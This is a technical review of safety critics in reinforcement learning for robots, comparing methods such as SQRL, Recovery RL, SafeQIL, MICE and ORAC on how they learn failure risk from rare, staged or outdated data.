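| Cube rotation | 90° | 135° | +50% |

The main comparison was with SAC, which went through the same two phases without a safety critic. Other baselines used an ensemble of ten reward critics, optimised performance in bad outcomes, or added a risk penalty to the objective.

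In the navigation environment, every method learned a good policy, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1%. With SQRL, the four-legged robot learned to run faster while falling about 5% of the time. With SAC, it fell roughly three times as often. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but SAC was better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their filtered policy can be overly cautious on this task.

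SQRL also made learning steadier than it was with SAC, whose reward fell sharply several times during fine-tuning, mainly when the agent tried unsafe behaviour that ended the episode early. A filter that prevents some of these failures gives the agent longer episodes to learn from.

The evidence for transfer is more limited, because these shifts were mild. The robot's body and the hazards stayed the same, and the target tasks were harder versions of the original ones. A policy that explores while aiming for 0.3 m/s probably reaches 0.4 m/s sometimes, so the critic may have had some relevant data. Friction increased, so we learn little from this test about slippery floors. Srinivasan and colleagues also randomised the robot's foot friction and the masses of its body and legs, and report that the agent could still learn safely. They left tests on real robots to future work.

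The experiments also record falls, drops and reward for the whole system, but not how often the critic missed unsafe actions or raised false alarms before and after the task changed. The 5% of falls may come from the shift or from errors the critic already made in pre-training. We also can't tell from the cube results how many of the refused actions would have been safe.

### Harder tests of the same kind of critic

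Srinivasan and colleagues found that the threshold gave them useful control over risk. In the navigation environment, an ε of 0.05 made the agent walk around the lava, and an ε of 0.2 made it cross the bridge. The threshold was much harder to use in the 2025 paper on latent-space reachability, which tested an SQRL-style critic on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

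| Filter | Success | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL-style, ε = 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style, ε = 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced accidents from 14 to 11 but left 33 more trials unfinished. Unlike the original, this critic learned inside a learned simulation and predicted the risk under a policy that always takes the least risky action. Still, the result suggests that a small rise in the risk estimates may be enough to disable a filter. A shift that raised every estimate by 0.05 would block the same actions as lowering the threshold did.

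In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) compared SQRL's critic with a reachability critic in indoor navigation from camera images. They trained the robot in a simple simulation and then in a more realistic setting, and finally tested it in real rooms. The reachability critic led to significantly fewer violations in both later stages. They attribute this to its training signal. SQRL's critic learns only whether the robot failed, so it receives the same signal whether the robot stops 10 centimetres from a ledge or three metres away. A reachability critic receives the distance, so it can learn from near misses. As with the block-lifting result, the researchers who made the comparison were also proposing the reachability method.

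Jie Tan and Chelsea Finn, who both worked on SQRL, later worked on MESA, a method for larger changes in dynamics. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes learned risk predictors as "not easily transferable to new environments". The tests included simulated running robots that lost all power in a joint, and a cart balancing a pole 25% longer than the longest one in training. The agents could not observe these changes directly. MESA uses meta-learning to train a critic on data from several environments so that it adapts quickly to a small dataset from a new one. This reduced violations during learning by up to half compared with earlier methods.

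Luo and colleagues need the small dataset because they drop SQRL's assumption that old data are enough. For one of the running robots, it held 40,000 transitions, including 2,400 violations. They found that a quarter of this amount worked almost as well, but an eighth did not. If the proportion of violations stayed the same, even the quarter would contain about 600, all of which must come from the new environment.

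## Learning about danger from few failures: Recovery RL

Collecting even a quarter of the dataset that Luo and colleagues used would mean causing several hundred violations. One option is to cause them on purpose before the agent starts the task. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) recorded a set of staged failures and trained a safety critic on them before letting the agent learn. They also counted the failures in each dataset, so their results give some idea of how many a critic needs.

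### Staging the failures

Recovery RL's critic predicts the same quantity as SQRL's. After refusing an action, however, Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's predicted risk. One version outputs a low-risk action directly. A model-based version learns to predict the robot's motion and plans several steps ahead.

To stage failures in the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In the object extraction tasks, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks around it. The researchers guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, so that it sometimes knocked a block over.

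Recovery RL also tested its method on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only small camera images. Its collisions were staged the same way as in the navigation tasks.

The first three columns of figures describe the staged data. The last column gives the share of later violations during learning that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. Where two figures appear, the second is for the model-based version.

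| Task | Transitions | Violations | Share | Recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% | – |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% | – |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% | 83%, 86% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% | 95%, 98% |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% | 55%, 27% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% | 72%, 58% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% | 0% |

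The critic trains on the staged data for 10,000 steps before the agent attempts the task. The agent then adds new transitions to the staged data in the critic's replay buffer, and the critic trains on a batch of 1,000 transitions after each step the agent takes.

### What the staged failures achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the surgical robot. Four of the five earlier methods in the simulated comparison, including SQRL, used a critic pre-trained on the same failures. The comparison therefore supports using a separate recovery policy, but it doesn't show how much the failures helped.

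The evidence that the staged failures matter comes from experiments on the object extraction task that changed one part of the method at a time. Recovery RL performed much worse without pre-training. Keeping the pre-training but switching off the later updates did far less harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues also cut the staged dataset from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and performance stayed good, but it deteriorated with smaller datasets. If violations made up the same share of the 1,000 transitions as of the full dataset, about 18 violations were enough for good performance.

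Eighteen failures is encouragingly few, but the critic worked with the same blocks in the same simulator as in the staged data. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how many failures a critic needs if the floor, the load or the hazard changes later.

The last column of the table shows that the number of failures isn't a good guide to the critic's quality either. If the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened, the critic had detected the danger; otherwise it had missed it. In object extraction, the critic detected nearly all of the dangers. On the surgical robot, it detected none of those that ended in a violation, although violations made up six times as large a share of its training data.

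The surgical robot's threshold was 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.55, so a correct critic would have refused any action that led to a certain collision within five steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the bottleneck on this task. The critic had to recognise danger from images of 48 by 64 pixels, which is probably much harder than recognising it from exact positions.

The high percentages for the other tasks somewhat overstate how well the critic did, because the researchers attributed a violation to the recovery policy even if the critic raised the alarm too late. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes late alarms in a task where a cart balances a pole. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the switch came too late. They also suspect that the safety policy had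 little training on the states where it failed.

### How long it takes to see a failure

Without staging, a designer has to wait for failures to happen. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 independent episodes without one. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

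A robot that fails once in 1,000 episodes on average would have three failures in 3,000 episodes on average, and a 5% chance of having none. It would need about 363,000 episodes to record as many violations as the object extraction dataset contains, which would take 252 days of continuous operation at one minute per episode.

Three failures are also too few to test a critic. If the critic flagged all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63%, because a critic that catches only 37% of failures has a 5% chance of catching three in a row. The same shortage affects the choice of a threshold by conformal calibration. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports an extreme case in which two tasks had no violations during evaluation, so their miss rates could not be calculated.

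The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and the rate stays the same, so it no longer holds if the floor or the robot's policy changes partway through.

### Rare examples and the edge of danger

A critic can also learn poorly from the failures it has, because safe examples heavily outnumber them. If each of the 3,000 episodes lasts 100 steps, three of the 300,000 transitions end in failure. A critic that always predicted no danger would be correct on about 99.999% of them. A random batch of 1,000 transitions would contain a failure only about 1% of the time, while a batch of the same size from the staged object extraction data would contain about 18 failures.

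The usual remedy is to show the critic failures more often, as Ju and colleagues do with their separate buffer of unsafe samples. This also inflates the critic's risk estimates. Suppose 1% of real situations are unsafe, but unsafe situations make up half of every training batch. The odds of danger in the training data are then 99 times the real odds, and a critic that fits its batches perfectly will output 50% when the true risk is 1%. A filter with a 10% threshold would refuse the action unless the designer corrected the output. Ju and colleagues expect that replaying unsafe samples will help keep their critic calibrated, but that depends on the share of unsafe samples they choose.

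Showing the critic the same three failures thousands of times also teaches it nothing about failures it hasn't seen. Where the failures happen matters as much as how many there are. Suppose every recorded fall began within 10 centimetres of the ledge, and on every safe run the robot turned back at least 2 metres away. The robot needs half a metre to brake, but the data fit any minimum safe distance between 0.1 and 2 metres equally well. A hundred more falls from 10 centimetres would not narrow that range.

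Tests inside the gap are far more useful. If the robot first tries to brake at the midpoint, 1.05 metres, and then each time at the midpoint of the remaining gap, five tests narrow the gap to 6 centimetres. Two of the five end in a fall. The limit also depends on speed, load and the floor, so the robot would need such tests under many conditions. However, a critic can interpolate between those conditions if the limit changes smoothly.

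This may partly explain why so few transitions were enough for object extraction. The noisy gripper movements probably produced both successes and accidents from nearly the same positions, which is the data a critic needs to learn the boundary. The staged collisions in the navigation tasks also passed through the boundary region, but the agent was always heading for the obstacle, so they contain few examples of it turning away at the last moment.

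Ordinary experience contains little of either. *Real-DRL* (2025), a paper on learning in physical systems, points out that a system rarely visits states near its safety limit and that random sampling from the buffer can't guarantee enough of them. Its method stores these cases in a separate buffer and draws more of each batch from it as the system gets closer to the limit. The method can only draw on cases that have already been recorded.

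### A working filter removes its own evidence

A successful filter makes failures even rarer. Suppose the unfiltered policy would fail in 5% of episodes and the filter prevents 98% of these failures. Over 1,000 episodes, the critic gets one new example of a failure instead of 50. That example shows where the critic was wrong, but the critic no longer gets new evidence about the 49 dangers it recognised.

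When Recovery RL's recovery policy replaces an action, neither the task policy nor the safety critic learns what the replaced action would have done. The task policy trains on the result as though its own proposal had caused it, which teaches it that the proposal leads to an intervention. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the object extraction task. The critic trains on the action the robot actually took.

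*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a more severe version, in which a safety policy collects all the data. The buffer then contains only safe actions, such as movements that may never grasp a bag. Once deployed, the critic has to judge actions it has probably never encountered, such as dragging the bag along a table. It may be excellent at estimating what the safety policy can achieve, but the filter needs estimates for the task policy's actions.

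Learning agents can also forget which states are dangerous. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents tend to return periodically to catastrophic states after learning a policy that no longer visits them. They trained a separate model to predict imminent catastrophe and lowered the agent's reward estimates accordingly. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent had mastered the video game Pong, yet the probability of a catastrophic action under its policy kept varying between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 0.3. The forgetting in these cases occurred in the agents' policies, but it also affects the critic that a safety filter depends on if that critic keeps training on recent, safe data.

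Recovery RL keeps its staged failures in the buffer, which helps, but their share shrinks as safe experience accumulates. After 80,000 further transitions without a violation, the 363 staged violations in object extraction would make up 0.36% of the buffer. A random batch of 1,000 would contain about four of them, down from 18. The buffer for this task holds 100,000 transitions, so it would then be full, and an ordinary buffer would start overwriting its oldest data, which are the staged data.

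A protected store of failures, such as Ju and colleagues' unsafe buffer or Gao and colleagues' memory of unsafe states, avoids the dilution. But it cannot include hazards the agent has never encountered.

### Simulated failures and harmless ones

A simulator can produce any number of failures at no risk, and a designer can start the simulated robot where the boundary is uncertain. SQRL can pre-train on these failures, but the critic's boundary will be in the wrong place if the real robot needs more distance to brake than the simulated one. Staging failures on the real robot avoids this error but puts the hardware at risk, and it covers only the hazards the designer thought of.

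Sometimes the real robot can fail harmlessly. In a second experiment with the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues replaced the printed obstacles with an invisible zone the arm had to avoid. The arm could enter the zone without hitting anything, and the critic trained on 10,000 transitions of real motion. A designer could mark a false ledge in the middle of a platform in the same way. This works well if the danger depends on position, but not if it depends on contact, as when a block topples.

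### One label for a whole run

People can also watch recorded runs and label the unsafe ones, which avoids writing down every hazard as a formula. Labelling every step would take a long time, so *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses a single label, safe or unsafe, for a whole run or part of one. Its method, TraCeS, then has to infer which steps were responsible.

It does this by splitting the probability that a run of T steps is safe into one factor per step:

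$$\hat{P}(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat{P}_t^{\Delta}, \qquad 0 \le \hat{P}_t^{\Delta} \le 1.$$

Each factor is the estimated probability of safety after the step divided by the probability before it. If the estimate is 0.95 before a step and 0.19 after it, the factor is 0.2, and the step gets much of the blame. If the estimate doesn't change, the factor is 1. Training adjusts the factors until their products match the labels. Since no factor exceeds 1, a later step can't make an unsafe run safe again, which is reasonable for falls and for costs that only accumulate.

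A standard constrained learning algorithm then uses the logarithms of the factors as safety scores for each step. Low and Kumar tested this on 12 simulated tasks, in which a run was unsafe if its total cost exceeded a limit of 25. TraCeS received neither the true costs nor the limit, yet its average cost was below 25 on every task, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. An algorithm that received both went over the limit on five tasks, though it usually earned more reward than TraCeS.

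The labels are sparse per run, but there are many in total. TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled runs per task, even though it used labels only where its scores were most uncertain. At 30 seconds per label, a person would need between 22 and 74 hours. These labels were in addition to an existing labelled dataset, which was used to pre-train the model until it was about 95% accurate.

A script with access to the true costs, not a person, assigned the labels, so every label was correct and consistent. A person would label some runs inconsistently, especially those with a total cost near 25, which determine the boundary. Low and Kumar found that the inferred blame concentrates just after the total reaches 25. A model trained on such labels is therefore good at finding the step that used up the budget, but it may assign less blame to earlier mistakes.

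Labels also don't remove the need for failures, because someone or something has to produce the unsafe runs. A labelled dataset goes out of date as the policy changes, so Low and Kumar retrain their model on newly labelled runs, mixed with old data so that it doesn't forget. They warn that without retraining, the model could give the policy wrong guidance.

### Inferring danger from safe demonstrations

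Learning about danger from safe behaviour alone would require no examples of failure. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try this with SafeQIL in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The agent learns from a person's safe demonstrations and never sees a cost or an unsafe label. However, it observes the reward and still explores for a million steps, so it may well violate the constraints while it learns.

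SafeQIL's critic predicts a mixture of reward and safety, and there is no separate safety critic. High values mean that an action is promising. The danger is that the critic overrates a rewarding action that no demonstrator took, such as fetching a crate from the rim of the platform.

A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations rather than from the agent's own runs. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty of log φ(s) in place of the task reward. The penalty is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01.

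SafeQIL also puts a ceiling on the value of every action in an unfamiliar state. It looks up a similar demonstrated state s<sub>D</sub>, and computes the ceiling from the reward r<sub>D</sub> there and the critic's value for the next demonstrated step:

$$B(s) = r_D + \gamma\,Q(s'_D,a'_D), \qquad \text{loss} = (1-\varphi(s))\,\max\{0,\ Q(s,a)-B(s)\}^2.$$

This training term pushes the critic's value down when it is above the ceiling and otherwise has no effect. The value of the crate at the rim can therefore be about as high as what the demonstrator earned in a similar position, but not much higher. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that true values obey a bound of this kind when each state is definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but the proof does not cover the probabilities that the discriminator outputs.

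The SafeQIL experiments used 40 demonstrations, collected by keyboard control, for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks: reaching a goal among hazards, circling within boundaries, pressing buttons with a car, and pushing an object with a car. The demonstrations incurred no safety cost. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, which was trained to maximize reward without constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC reward | SAC cost | Human reward |
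|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.27 | 34.22 | 27.47 | 49.15 | 11.39 |
| Circle | 27.06 | 29.28 | 58.81 | 392.20 | 24.28 |
| Button | −3.81 | 70.11 | 19.49 | 299.27 | 14.11 |
| Push | −0.62 | 57.20 | 1.50 | 245.36 | 7.46 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 92%, but it earned less than half of SAC's reward on every task, and its reward was negative on both car tasks. Its costs were also still far above zero, the demonstrators' cost. On the circle task, an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint from the demonstrations had a cost of 5.49 with almost the same reward.

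The evidence that the ceiling helps is weak. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34.22 to 29.02, although the cost varied more across the three training runs. Removing the term that penalises unfamiliar states raised the average cost to 44.99, so this penalty seems to matter more than the ceiling.

Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that SafeQIL depends on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, that its discriminator may be miscalibrated far from them, and that its way of finding a similar state is simple. Each of these limitations can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough. Safe demonstrations also don't show exactly where danger begins. If the demonstrator always stays 2 metres from the ledge, danger could begin at 1.9 metres or at 0.1. SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as suspect, which is sensible when no other information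 is available, but many unfamiliar states are safe.

More demonstrations did not reliably help. With 320 demonstrations instead of 40, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34 to 44 on the goal task and from 57 to 77 on the pushing task. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, so that the data paired similar states with conflicting actions.

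## Critics that lag behind a changing policy

If SafeQIL's demonstrator did change habits over several days, the agent learned from a mixture of slightly different policies. An agent that learns by trial and error creates such a mixture itself, because its policy changes with every update while its replay buffer still holds runs from earlier versions. Most safety critics estimate how risky an action is if the agent follows its current policy afterwards, so the correct estimate changes with the policy even when the environment stays the same.

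### Averaging over two policies

Suppose the robot stands near the ledge and turns onto a path along the rim. Its early policy drives slowly there and falls on 1% of runs. After more training, the robot drives fast to collect more crates and falls on 20% of runs. The buffer holds 1,000 runs that began with this turn, 950 under the old policy and 50 under the new one. Ignoring the discount, a critic that learns the average outcome predicts

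$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0195,$$

or about 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the filter allows the turn, although the robot now falls one time in five after making it.

The average fall rate reaches 5% only when the new policy accounts for 21% of the runs. If the buffer keeps all 950 old runs, this takes about 253 runs under the new policy, including about 51 falls. More data from the old policy would only reduce the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the average is already 0.4 percentage points, so an uncertainty estimate based on the amount of data would not reveal the problem.

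The mixture can also cause false alarms. If the old policy fell on 20% of runs and the new one on 1%, the critic would predict 19% and block the turn. The robot would then collect no new runs along the rim, and the prediction would stay too high.

A filter also checks every later action, so it may still stop the robot from speeding up once it is on the path. In that case the stale critic only delays the refusal, but if the robot has a long braking distance, the delay may cause a fall. Agents that train under a cost budget often have no filter. Their critic affects only how training changes the policy, so nothing catches the error while the robot is driving.

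### Old transitions with new actions

This averaging error arises when the critic learns from complete outcomes, as Ju and colleagues' critic does from labels covering the next H steps. A bootstrapped critic uses only single transitions from the old runs, such as the robot turning and arriving on the path, and these remain valid under the new policy. It combines them with the new policy's next action, which is to drive fast.

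If the buffer contains enough fast driving along the rim, the critic can learn that it leads to a fall 20% of the time. It will then assign a 20% risk to the turn, even in the old runs that ended safely. If the buffer contains only slow driving, the critic has to extrapolate to fast driving, and its estimate may be close to the 1% it learned for slow driving. The prediction for the turn is then far too low again, this time because of extrapolation error. Deleting the old runs would fix the averaging error but not this one, because the buffer would still lack examples of fast driving.

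A bootstrapped critic can also lag because training takes time. Suppose each update moves its prediction 1% of the remaining distance towards a correct target of 0.20. Starting from 0.01, the prediction needs 24 updates to pass the 5% threshold. Predictions for earlier states take longer, since their targets depend on this one. If the policy changes again in the meantime, the correct value changes too.

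Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, point out a related error in how agents check whether they are within budget. Earlier methods averaged the cost critic's predictions of remaining cost over states from the replay buffer. But the budget covers a whole episode, and most states in the buffer come from the middle of one. If a robot incurs a cost of 10 spread evenly over an episode, the remaining cost is 10 at the start but about 5 at an average state, so the robot would appear to meet a budget of 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore store the starting states separately and average the critic's predictions over those. The policy doesn't affect where episodes start, so the stored states do not go out of date, although the critic's predictions for them still can.

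### How a policy finds underrated regions

When a critic guides a policy, each one's errors affect the other's. Suppose the critic underestimates the danger along the northern rim, where there are many crates. Training favours actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so the policy starts going there.

The critic is slow to learn that this choice is risky. With a 20% risk of falling per run, the robot has a 33% chance of completing its first five runs without a fall. When it does fall, the buffer gains one informative transition, which random batches will seldom include. Bootstrapping then has to propagate the higher risk estimate back to the point where the robot could still have turned away. Meanwhile, the policy keeps sending the robot to the northern rim.

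Eventually the critic's estimate of the danger at the northern rim rises, and the policy shifts to another place with many crates. It will tend to choose one where the critic's estimate is also too low, perhaps the eastern rim, and the same sequence begins again. Even if the critic is wrong about only 5% of the platform, a policy trained against it may spend most of its time there, while a robot that wandered at random would seldom be affected by the errors.

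Gao and colleagues describe the first half of this loop. They explain that agents violate constraints during training because underestimated costs make rewarding but unsafe actions look safe, and bootstrapping spreads the error. Li and colleagues similarly found that, in five simulated navigation tasks, their critic underestimated cost early in training, while the agent was exceeding its cost limit. Both problems faded as training continued. Neither paper tracks the policy from one region of underestimated cost to the next, so the second half of the loop is a plausible inference with less direct support.

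The direction of the bias can also change during training, because agents with a cost budget keep adjusting the weight they give to predicted cost. In a hopping task with a speed limit, Zhang and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and found that the critic could overestimate or underestimate cost depending on the weight. A policy with a weight of 0 ignores predicted cost, but as the weight grows, the policy increasingly favors actions with low cost estimates.

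The correction uses several cost critics, drops either some of the lowest or some of the highest predictions, and averages the rest. During training, it adjusts how many to drop by running the current policy and comparing the total actual costs with the predictions. The number dropped provably controls the expected bias, under the simplifying assumption that all actions at the next state have the same true reward and cost values.

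### A memory of recent danger: MICE

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises the critic's estimates near unsafe states stored in its memory. They designed it to correct underestimation in CPO and PID Lagrangian, two on-policy algorithms, which collect new runs with the current policy before each update. They plot the bias over training but give no average figure. Since these algorithms don't reuse old runs, stale replay data cannot explain the bias. The critic may still lag behind the policy by an update or so, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this lag from the effect of training the policy to favor low estimates.

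MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy reached, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state s it finds the ten nearest stored states, at distances l<sub>1</sub> to l<sub>10</sub>, and computes an extra cost:

$$c^{I}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{l_i^2 + 0.001}}.$$

If all ten distances are 0, the extra cost is 3.2. If they are all 0.1, it is 0.95, and if they are all 1, it is 0.10. MICE then rescales the extra cost, multiplies it by a factor β, and adds it to the ordinary cost in the critic's training target. Bootstrapping carries the increase back to states from which the robot could reach the danger.

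The factor β rises when the critic's estimates are below the actual costs on the current policy's runs, and falls when they are above. The update formula also multiplies β by γ<sup>n</sup> at the n-th update, so that the extra cost fades and the critic can converge to the true cost. With the paper's γ of 0.99, γ<sup>n</sup> is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth. Taken literally, the formula would add almost no extra cost for a hazard that the policy first reaches late in training. Late discoveries don't affect the convergence proof, because it assumes a critic stored as a table and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair.

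Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with six training runs of 10 million steps each. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or drive in circles without leaving a marked area. In the other four, robots had to run under a speed limit. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the average cost per episode had to stay at or below 25. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded this cost limit much less than earlier methods and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. However, if each unsafe step costs 1, the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so an agent with no "constraint violations" may still act unsafely.

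Gao and colleagues also compared MICE with a simpler correction that trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction. The simpler correction reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to the correlation between the two critics' errors.

If the memory holds only recent experience from the previous policy, a robot that avoids the northern rim for several updates will lose its record of the danger there. Gao and colleagues say the memory helps agents remember hazards, but this depends on how long unsafe states stay in it. For driving, where collecting unsafe states is too costly, they suggest filling the memory from an existing dataset and resampling it to correct for distribution shift.

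### Exploring where critics disagree: ORAC

Overestimates can persist too, as in the example of the refused turn. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route averages 4.7, which is within the budget of 5. But it costs 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so an agent that must meet the budget even in those episodes should take the long route.

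WCSAC, an earlier algorithm that judges a policy by its worst outcomes, found the long route in six of ten training runs. When there was a 10% chance of a guard, it found the route in only three. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the critic overestimated the cost of the long route, so the agent did not explore it enough. Their own method, ORAC, found the route in all ten runs in the first setting and in eight with the 10% chance of a guard.

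ORAC trains several cost critics and explores using an optimistic estimate of cost, equal to their average prediction minus a multiple of their standard deviation. With a budget of 10 and a multiple of 1, an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 give an estimate of 8, so the agent may try the action. If the critics nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 11 and the agent is more likely to avoid it. The agent uses the optimistic estimate only to collect data, and the policy it will use after training still relies on a cautious one.

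Outside the maze, the benefits were smaller. One simulated task involved pressing buttons among moving obstacles, with a budget of 10 for the average cost of the worst half of episodes. ORAC's cost was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, but the standard deviation across ORAC's ten training runs was 3.5, larger than the difference. When the budget applied to the worst quarter of episodes, both methods exceeded it, WCSAC with 11.4 and ORAC with 12.7.

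ORAC corrects overestimates by sending the agent to places where the critics might be too pessimistic, but this also sends it to places where they are too optimistic. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe after training.

In driving experiments, Li and colleagues compared ORAC with their own method, COX-Q, which limits how far exploration may raise the predicted cost. Both methods used the same type of critic, so the difference in their results comes mainly from how the agents explore. SACLag and CAL also reuse old data, but they don't seek out uncertain actions. CPPOPID learns only from fresh runs. The table adds up results from three traffic scenarios, each with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test episodes.

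| Method | Crashes and road departures in training | Collisions in testing | Timeouts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC's final policy collided less often than CAL's, but during training its car crashed or left the road 2.7 times as often. ORAC also failed to finish 887 of the 2,000 overtaking episodes in time, and a car that holds back has fewer chances to collide, so its test result is less impressive than it looks. COX-Q collided about as rarely as ORAC in testing, and its car crashed or left the road less than half as often in training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these scenarios, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

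COX-Q relies on its critic to limit exploration. Li and colleagues warn that this limit does not control the cost of collecting data when the critic's estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. In their navigation tasks, where costs are rare, COX-Q and ORAC-style exploration performed about the same as a version without either. They conclude that underestimated cost is the main obstacle in such tasks and that the choice of exploration method matters less.

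### Fresher data, smaller steps and more updates

Training the critic only on recent data removes most of the averaging error, and SQRL's buffer of recent filtered runs partly serves this purpose. In the rim example, a critic trained on just the 50 runs under the new policy would estimate a risk of about 20%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the estimate would almost certainly exceed the 5% threshold. If the policy changed so fast that only five runs were recent, those runs would include no falls a third of the time. A shorter buffer therefore reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, especially when failures are rare.

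Relying on fresh data also slows learning. CPPOPID can't reuse old runs, so it learns less from the same number of steps. It had more crashes and road departures in training than any other method in the table, and more collisions in testing. On the running tasks, COX-Q trains its critics on the full buffer but uses the average cost of recent runs to decide how far the agent may explore. An out-of-date critic then has less influence on how much risk the agent takes, although this limit can adjust only after the costs have occurred.

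A designer can also slow down the policy so that old data stay relevant for longer. CPO and one version of MICE limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change, to about 0.01 per update. Conservative Safety Critics, another method, derives a bound on failures from such a limit. But the limit applies to the average over the states that the old policy visited. If the probability of speeding up at one state rises from 5% to 50%, the divergence there is 0.83. A single update can make this change at every state near the ledge if those states make up at most 1.2% of visits and the policy stays the same elsewhere. Dangerous states tend to be rare, so a limit on the average restricts changes there the least. Small updates also add up, so a policy that changes slightly a hundred times may end up very different from the one that filled most of the buffer.

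The third option is to update the critic more times for each step the agent takes. This helps a bootstrapped critic catch up, like the one in the example that needed 24 updates to pass the threshold. It doesn't help a critic that averages old outcomes, because that critic would only fit the 2% more exactly. It also doesn't help with missing actions, because every extra update trains the critic on the same guesses. CAL normally uses many updates per step, and Li and colleagues credit it with strong safety and efficient learning. In their own comparison, they ran CAL with one update per step because they expected more updates to make it too conservative when costs are rare.

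### Values for the best available policy

A more radical solution is to have the critic predict something that doesn't depend on the task policy, such as the best-action reachability value that Fisac and colleagues' critic learns. Castellano, Min and colleagues do the same for a yes-or-no notion of safety in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator*. With I(s) again marking failure states, their critic b satisfies

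$$b(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

A value of 1 means that failure is unavoidable after the action, and 0 means that the robot can still avoid it forever. The minimum over a′ replaces the task policy's next action. In the rim example, the turn is safe under both the old policy and the new one if the robot can still stop or drive slowly afterwards. Every transition in the buffer remains valid, whichever policy produced it. The filter must keep monitoring the robot after the turn, because a low value means only that later actions can prevent failure, not that the task policy will choose them.

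Castellano and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, every solution of this equation defines a region where the robot can stay safe forever, except the solution that outputs 1 everywhere. To keep training away from that exception, they supply some state-action pairs already known to be safe. They tested the method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using five possible torques and a small grid of known-safe pairs near the upright position. The method failed less often during training than Fisac and colleagues' discounted critic and was almost perfectly safe afterwards. The discounted critic was safe in every test episode only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

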